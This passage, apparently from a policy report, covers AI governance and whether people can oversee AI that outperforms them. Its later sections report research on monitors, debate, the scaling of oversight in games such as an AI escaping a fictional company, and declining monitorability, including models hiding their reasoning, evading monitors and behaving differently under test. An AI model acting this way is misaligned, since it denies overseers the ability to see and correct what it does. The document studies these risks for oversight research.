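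The letter carries weight because its signatories run the body that has tested these models. It is also a judgement about the future that its signatories admit is very uncertain, and AISI would gain influence if the government acted on it.

Burnham responded with four principles: human control at every level, transparency about risks, independent verification, and using AI for good. Independent verification could include experts who work inside the companies. If Parliament turned the principles into law, AISI or another body could gain most of what it lacks. So far the principles give it no new powers, and Burnham presented them as the start of a conversation.

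### The public

All of these overseers act for the public, but they may not consult it. Smuha would give members of the public a role of their own through three mechanisms borrowed from environmental law. To see how these would work, suppose a company is about to release an assistant that tens of millions of voters will ask about politics.

The first mechanism is public oversight through compulsory impact assessments. The company would have to assess in advance how the assistant might affect elections, and the public could comment. For example, a small party might point out that the assistant never mentions it.

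Second, an independent public body would monitor the assistant after its release, for example by testing its political answers every month, and publish the results. The company might do this too, but voters have little reason to trust a company's report on its own neutrality.

The third mechanism is a set of procedural rights. People could request information about the system, take part in public decisions about it and go to court, all without proving that it had harmed them personally. An association of voters could therefore challenge an unlawful system even if none of its members could show that the assistant had changed their vote. These rights address the obstacles Smuha finds in laws built around individual victims. Europeans already have similar rights on environmental matters under the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty.

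The EU has adopted something like the first mechanism for some high-risk systems. From 2 December 2027, certain deployers will have to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they use it and send the results to a regulator. Uuk reports that the Commission has invited comments on a draft template for these assessments until 15 January 2027. But the AI Act gives the public no general right to comment on each completed assessment before the system goes into use.

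Members of the public live with the effects of AI systems, so they can see some that officials overlook. But they can stop a system only through a court, a regulator or an election. Most people also lack the time and expertise to read a technical assessment, so organisations with paid staff would do most of the commenting. Those organisations have their own interests, and rival companies might use a right to sue to delay a competitor. People have used environmental reviews to hold up useful projects such as housing and wind farms. Setting short deadlines and limiting the right to systems with very many users would reduce that risk.

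### The United States and China

A national overseer cannot stop a model in another country. Since American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models, an agreement between those two governments would cover more of the danger than any law described so far.

The US and China moved closer to an agreement on AI in 2026, though mostly in words. After a summit in September, the US government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Amodei welcomes the channel, which he calls a hotline. It lets one government explain, for example, that an attack on the other's networks came from a runaway AI agent and not from an army, but it does not oblige either government to prevent the attack.

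Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, while China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement. Two years earlier, the White House's written account of a meeting between Xi and President Biden did include a narrower understanding, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

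Even a written promise that humans will be "involved" could mean very little. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a target software has chosen is involved in the same sense as the loan officer who clicks "confirm". A useful agreement would have to settle how much time and information the officer gets and whether an attack goes ahead if she does nothing. Compliance would also be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot tell by looking at a drone whether its software waits for approval, and an army could change the software after they left.

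A broader group of countries may try next. Burnham wants an agreement on AI from the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says the central principle is that humans always retain control over AI systems. According to Uuk, the EU is renewing its push for a global pact, and Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI. None of these would yet have the power to inspect a data centre or stop a training run.

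### Legal duty or voluntary commitment

The best argument for voluntary commitments is that nobody yet knows which precautions work. A company can try a 14-day wait one month and lengthen it the next, whereas a legislature may need years to correct a bad rule. Developers also have most of the expertise. Amodei adds that competition can spread good practice, because other companies tend to become interested in a safety practice when recruits tell them it is why they chose Anthropic.

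However, a commitment binds only the companies that make it, and only while they choose to keep it. If any one of five developers can create a danger, society depends on the least careful of them. Suppose each has an 80 per cent chance of keeping a burdensome promise for a year. If their choices are independent, the chance that all five keep it is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. Competition probably makes the choices dependent, because a company that sees a rival break the promise has a stronger reason to break its own. Mowshowitz also doubts Amodei's race to the top because a company can lead it only by racing towards superintelligence, and others then race too.

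A law can bind all five if they are within its reach. Critics most often object to the cost. Suppose the paperwork and testing need 50 specialists at $500,000 each, or $25 million a year. That is 5 per cent of revenue for a developer with $500 million and 0.05 per cent for one with $50 billion, so a fixed duty protects the largest companies from smaller rivals. California's revenue threshold is a sensible way to address this for now, but it becomes a weakness if a small company builds a dangerous model. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations also becomes a weakness if better methods let developers reach the same capabilities with less computing.

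Secrecy is a harder problem because there are good reasons for it. A full account of how agents got past a company's security would help the next attacker. SB 53 therefore lets developers redact what they publish to protect security and trade secrets, but they must explain the redactions where they can and keep the full text. But a company can also redact information just because it is embarrassing. Liam Byrne, the MP who chairs the committee behind *Guardrails for growth*, told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence on how it uses AI to keep AI safe. Readers cannot tell from a redacted page why it was redacted. The remedy is to let someone independent read the whole document. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier company to have evaluators inside it with roughly an employee's access, and Anthropic has begun working with some evaluators.

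Those evaluators could come to see things as the company does, which is one form of capture, the tendency of a regulator to serve those it regulates. The pool of experts is small. Of the people who wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined Anthropic, one OpenAI and one the California office that receives incident reports. These moves show how often the same people may go between AI companies and the bodies that oversee them, though they are not evidence of bias in the work. Rasser argues that having no agency is worse, because in June a private company's unchecked claim determined what the government did. That is a convincing reason to have an agency, but the agency would still need safeguards. Fixed terms for its leaders, public reasons for its decisions and a right of appeal to a court would help, as would the limits on service that Laux proposes for auditors.

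The last objection is that careful countries will fall behind careless ones. Amodei rejects a general pause partly for this reason, writing that authoritarian states must not build AI first. The objection is serious for any measure that slows development by months, but much weaker for duties to report incidents, admit testers and maintain a way to shut a model down, which might require some staff and a few days. Its strength also depends on how long a slowdown needs to last. Amodei thinks America's lead leaves room for reasonable precautions. Lifland believes making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the lead over China, so he wants the United States to pause AI research and seek an international agreement. If China refused, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing to China.

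The case for making the less burdensome duties compulsory is therefore already strong, since they don't require anyone to know which safety methods work, and they produce the evidence that would settle that question. The power to block a model is more contentious. Amodei would let the government block a model's training or release when its capabilities outgrow its safeguards, through a defined procedure that avoids secret or arbitrary decisions. Like Green's proposal for public agencies, this would make the developer prove its case first. Lifland supports the power but doubts that disputes over it can be avoided, because the science of assessing these risks is too immature. He would rather limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research. An inspector can count chips and hours without deciding whether a model is safe, but a limit that ignores safety would restrain careful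 and careless developers equally.

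## Can people oversee AI that outperforms them?

Someone who has to decide whether to override or stop an AI system needs to understand what it is doing, unlike an inspector who counts the company's chips it runs on. Three gaps can make this difficult. The system may act faster than people can follow (a speed gap), produce more than they can read (a volume gap), or do work they could not do themselves (an ability gap). Organisations can considerably narrow the speed and volume gaps with methods they already have, but the ability gap is harder to close.

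### Speed, volume and ability

The simplest way to oversee a system that acts faster than people can review is to delay only the actions that are hard to undo. An agent can draft 200 emails at its own pace if they stay in an outbox for an hour so a person can review them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes reducing the waiting with software that learns which of an agent's requests the responsible person would refuse and refuses them instantly. Only the person can approve a request. This works well when a wrong refusal merely wastes time, but poorly for an insulin pump, where refusing a dose can also do harm.

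When AI produces more work than people can review, they need to choose what to look at. A bank's officers, for example, might review only the decisions its software is least sure of. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a comparison in which sending only selected cases to people caught about 15 per cent more hidden misbehaviour than having them review everything, though this result comes from a single experiment. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) proposes that automated checks handle the many changes to code while people make the few underlying decisions.

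Automated checks produce false alarms, so one check is rarely enough. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day and 100 of them are harmful. A check that catches 80 per cent of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones raises 80 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones. At five minutes each, people would need 840 hours a day to read them. If a slower, more careful check then dismisses 99 per cent of the false alarms and keeps 90 per cent of the real ones, people have about 172 alarms to read, which takes 14 hours, but 28 of the 100 harmful actions get through. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system of this kind for the company's own agents, with several automated layers before a human responds.

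Delaying decisions or reviewing only a sample of them does little to help overseers who lack the ability to judge the work. A loan officer who has ten seconds for a file can do better with half an hour, but someone who knows no number theory won't be able to judge a new proof about prime numbers even after a month. Reading a random tenth of its pages won't help her either.

### When checking is easier than doing

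If checking work takes less skill than producing it, people can oversee work they could not have produced themselves. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 times 97 equals 8,051.

Mathematical proofs are now the most impressive example of AI outperforming people. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge released no readable paper, only about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that a written version would run to some 60,000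 pages.

The day after the release, the groups that maintain Lean and its mathematical library declared "full confidence" in the proof. They could do this because a small core program in Lean checks every step against fixed rules of logic. A step that breaks the rules fails, however clever or untrustworthy the proof's author is. Torres lists four much smaller questions that people had to settle: whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, whether the code runs, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean's core.

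At about the same time, a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis appeared, which another mathematician had written for people to read. Within hours, readers using AI reported problems in it. People therefore have better reason to believe the other proof, even though nobody can read it.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede object that a proof should be something people can share, understand and learn from. They may be right about the purpose of mathematics, but for oversight it matters more whether people can rely on the result, and in this case they can.

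People must still state correctly what the AI has to prove. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) observes that Fermat's Last Theorem has a short statement and a long, intricate proof, so a person can check the statement and let Lean check the proof. Outside mathematics, getting the statement right can be the hard part. Suppose an AI writes software for an insulin pump and proves that the pump never delivers more than ten units an hour. Lean can confirm the proof, but only someone who knows medicine will notice that this much insulin could kill a small child.

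### Advice that nobody can check

Much important work has no such test. Suppose a health minister asks an AI whether to close a small town's maternity ward, and it recommends closure in a 60-page report. Her officials can check the sources and arithmetic, but until the ward has closed they won't know whether the midwives will accept jobs in the next city, as the AI predicts. They will never see how the town would have fared if the ward had stayed open. The recommendation also depends on how much weight to give a longer journey for a woman in labour, and reasonable people disagree about that.

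The minister could ask for predictions she can test sooner, such as how many births the city hospital will handle next year, and keep a record of how often the AI is right. That is worth doing, but a good record on next year's births is weak evidence that the AI can predict the town's health in 20 years.

The way developers train models adds to the problem. When a program can't check a model's work, they rely heavily on ratings by people or other models, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). If raters can't tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one, training rewards both equally.

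Kapoor and colleagues see a gap between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. This is somewhat reassuring, because if the gap persists, AI will be furthest ahead of people where they can check its work most easily. But a minister may start to rely on AI's policy advice, which is harder to check, long before it is better than her officials' advice.

### One AI checking another

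When people cannot check an AI's work unaided, another AI might help by criticising an answer, arguing against it in a debate that a person judges, or monitoring an agent while it works. Researchers call the general problem of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger system "scalable oversight".

Elasky and colleagues tested whether criticism from a second strong model helps a weaker model judge a strong model's answers. The first model answered programming problems and logic puzzles, the second agreed or disagreed with the answer and explained why, and the weaker model decided whether the answer was right. They compared this with letting the first model defend its own answer unopposed. Criticism helped in three of five combinations of models, mainly because the weaker model's rate of accepting wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points.

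In the two combinations where criticism did not help, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking it. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so one independent critique may be enough. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, and every task had an answer that a program could check, unlike the minister's question.

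Debate can improve people's judgments too. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked members of the public to choose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The researchers ensured that about half of them started with a mistaken belief about the topic. After reading a short debate between two copies of a strong model, participants were right 57.6 per cent of the time, up from 41.3 per cent. Hearing a single AI adviser argue for one of the statements did not improve accuracy. Combining several people's answers in a weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

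This is real progress, but a coin toss would have been right half the time, and a minister would not want to choose policies with a method that is wrong a third of the time. Results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised one model's accuracy from about 85 to 90 per cent and appeared to lower another's from 85 to 79, although the fall could be due to chance. Debate helped the human judges more, but both models were still much more accurate than they were.

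The best format may also depend on the judge. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers worked through their disagreement step by step instead of debating. This improved the weakest AI judge's performance by 6.3 per cent on average but slightly reduced that of the stronger ones.

In all these methods, the checker also needs checking. People who cannot judge the agent's work may also be unable to judge the critic's objections, and a third model added to check the critic would itself need checking. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, warn that AI monitors are now the main oversight of the agents that developers run internally, and that developers often build the monitors from their own models. A flaw in that family of models could then affect both the agent and its monitor.

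People can end the chain of checkers checking checkers if they can test one without matching its ability. Planted errors work for AI checkers as they do for human reviewers, because the tester only has to know what she changed. Anthropic tested its automated check in a similar way, on commands it already knew were dangerous, and the check blocked far more of them than human testers did. But planted errors resemble mistakes people have already thought of, so a checker could catch them all and still miss a kind of error no one has imagined.

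Independent checks also help. monika_j and Hobbhahn want outside evaluators to work inside the developer and test its claims that monitors cover all internal uses, can detect an agent that goes rogue, and deserve trust. *Law at the Speed of AI* suggests requiring the checker to run on a different model from the agent it checks. But Gorbett and colleagues found that models from different families still share many errors.

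### How success falls as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how much weaker an overseer can be and still succeed. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to prevent the other from getting away with something, and rated the players on the Elo scale from chess. If the overseer's rating in a game is *G* and its opponent's is *H*, the overseer's chance of winning is

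1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

Players with equal ratings have an even chance of winning, and a player rated 400 points lower wins about one game in 11. Engels and colleagues then estimated how a model's skill in each game rises with its general ability. They took their measure of general ability from a public website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

They also considered oversight in stages, where a trusted model oversees a slightly more able one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Smaller gaps in ability make each stage easier, but every stage has to succeed. If each of four stages has a 90 per cent chance of success, the chance that all four succeed is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. More stages helped most in games that favoured the overseer, while a single stage was best in games that strongly favoured its opponent.

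The table shows the estimated chance of success with the optimal number of stages when the final system is 400 points more capable than the first overseer.

| Game | The overseer's task | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret opponent in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% |
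| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

A judge who guesses wins half of all debates, but guessing almost never wins the other games, so debate's much higher success rate is not directly comparable with theirs. The chance of successful oversight falls further as the gap between the overseer and the AI widens. By comparison, American regulators want the chance of serious damage to a nuclear reactor's core to stay below one in 10,000 a year.

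The experiment is better evidence about which kinds of oversight are promising than about the odds of controlling a real system. Its percentages don't measure those odds because the models were following instructions to deceive, many of the hidden flaws would have been obvious to a human programmer, and describing an escape in a story is much easier than carrying one out. In debate, more able judges did better, while more able debaters gained no advantage over the judges. Oversight methods with that property have a chance of keeping up as models improve.

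Engels and colleagues also show how small risks accumulate. If oversight of each new generation of models has a probability *p* of failing permanently, and a generation arrives every *τ* years, the chance that people are still in control after *t* years is (1 − *p*)^(*t*/*τ*). With a new generation every six months, that chance drops to one half in about three years and four months if *p* is 10 per cent, and in about 34 years if *p* is 1 per cent. The formula holds the risk constant, which is optimistic if the ability gap is growing.

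### Falling monitorability

An overseer who is less able than an agent depends heavily on seeing what the agent is doing. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. One important kind of evidence is the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a task before it answers or acts. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study from December 2025, found that a weak monitor did better against a strong agent, and gained more from extra computing time, when it could read this text. Researchers from several leading developers and AISI had already warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that monitoring the chain of thought was useful but fragile.

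*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2026) reports on AISI's tests of frontier models before their release. It finds that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

AISI measured how difficult a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing down any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for earlier models, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The more a model can do this way, the less an overseer learns from reading its reasoning. AISI also found that newer models are better able to control what their written reasoning contains when testers ask them to. In simulated tests where models were instructed to break the rules, a monitor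 that saw only their actions missed more violations by recent models than by earlier ones.

These tests measure what models can do when told to, so they don't show how often models behave this way in ordinary use. AISI thinks monitoring is still useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) similarly concludes, from measures it calls imperfect, that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

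AISI set out its advice in May 2026 in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on interviews with 25 experts. It advised developers to preserve the kinds of oversight that work now, measure how vulnerable these are to erosion, and invest in newer methods as a fallback, though it judged that the newer methods were not yet mature enough to make up for what might be lost. The experts disagreed about whether watching and blocking an agent's actions would be enough to prevent harm if nobody could follow its reasoning. If it would be enough, falling monitorability is a serious inconvenience, but if not, overseers need to know before release that the model itself is safe, which is much harder to establish.

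Keeping AI models easy to monitor can cost money. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a developer could sometimes replace a larger model with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model was just as capable and easier to monitor, but it needed more computing power, so a company under pressure to cut costs has a reason to choose the larger one.

### What people forget when they only supervise

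The ability gap can also widen because people lose skill. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about industrial control rooms, describes how this happens. Designers automate the routine work and leave people to take over when something unusual happens. Unusual situations demand more skill than routine ones, but operators who no longer do the routine work lose skill through lack of practice. The most reliable systems, which hardly ever need a human, may therefore require the most spending on training.

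Bainbridge called it "an impossible task" for people to check a machine that was given the decisions because it judges better than they do. Green made a similar objection decades later.

Recent evidence from medicine supports the worry about lost practice. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent in the three months after. The study compares two periods, so differences in patients or workload may explain some of the drop. If the doctors' skill did decline that much in three months, a hospital that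 switches off its AI after several years could miss many more adenomas than it did before adopting it.

Newcomers who rely on AI may never learn the skills needed to check its work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 mostly junior programmers learn an unfamiliar set of software tools, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz soon afterwards, those who had used AI averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The difference was largest on questions about finding faults in code, which reviewers of AI-written code have to do. The study covered only one short session, and programmers who asked the assistant for explanations learned more than those who let it write the code.

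Employers can respond by making people practise without AI. A hospital could have its doctors do one examination in ten unaided. If the AI really helps, those patients would get slightly worse care, which the hospital would accept as protection against a larger but uncertain loss. The case for practice is strongest where people must be able to take over quickly, and weak where nobody would do the work by hand again.

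### Better tools, slower development or less oversight

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines an "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight a process needs and how much it gets. An organisation can try to increase oversight, keep the need for it from growing, or argue that the need has fallen. Each approach depends on assumptions that its supporters have to defend.

Supporters of better tools want AI critics, monitors and proof checkers such as Lean to extend what people can oversee. This assumes the tools will improve at least as fast as the systems they check. Suppose a monitor misses 10 per cent of harmful actions this year, and next year agents take ten times as many actions, with the same share harmful. The monitor must then miss no more than 1 per cent to keep the number of missed harmful actions from rising, even if the agents become no more capable. Supporters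 must also assume that the checkers do not share the blind spots of the systems they check, and that people will find a substitute for Lean in work that has no formal proof. There is good evidence for these tools in mathematics and programming, but little in almost any other field.

Slowing development would give overseers time to catch up. Anthropic's training delay is a small example. The main assumption is that the extra time will produce better oversight. This is plausible for work that researchers can do with today's models, such as testing monitors or preserving readable reasoning. It is less plausible if some problems only appear in more capable systems, or if researchers need more capable AI to solve them. Supporters must also assume that competitors will slow down too, or are too far behind to matter.

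The remaining option, often a sensible one, is to accept less human oversight where AI has proved more reliable than people. If reviewers overturn more correct decisions than wrong ones, removing them helps the people whose cases they review, and Utah's pilots show how to withdraw review in stages. But showing that the AI is more reliable requires test cases that have known answers and resemble future cases. AISI's May report notes that frontier models are increasingly able to recognise tests and behave differently in them, so good test results may overstate how reliable a model is in use.

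Supporters of less oversight must also assume that mistakes are tolerable while the record builds up. Showing that serious failures occur in fewer than one case in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without one, by the same calculation as for Utah's pilots. A bank can collect that many in a few months, but nobody can build such a record for a disaster that can happen only once. A long run of good loan decisions can justify dismissing the reviewers, but it is almost no evidence about whether a society could do without the power to shut the model down.
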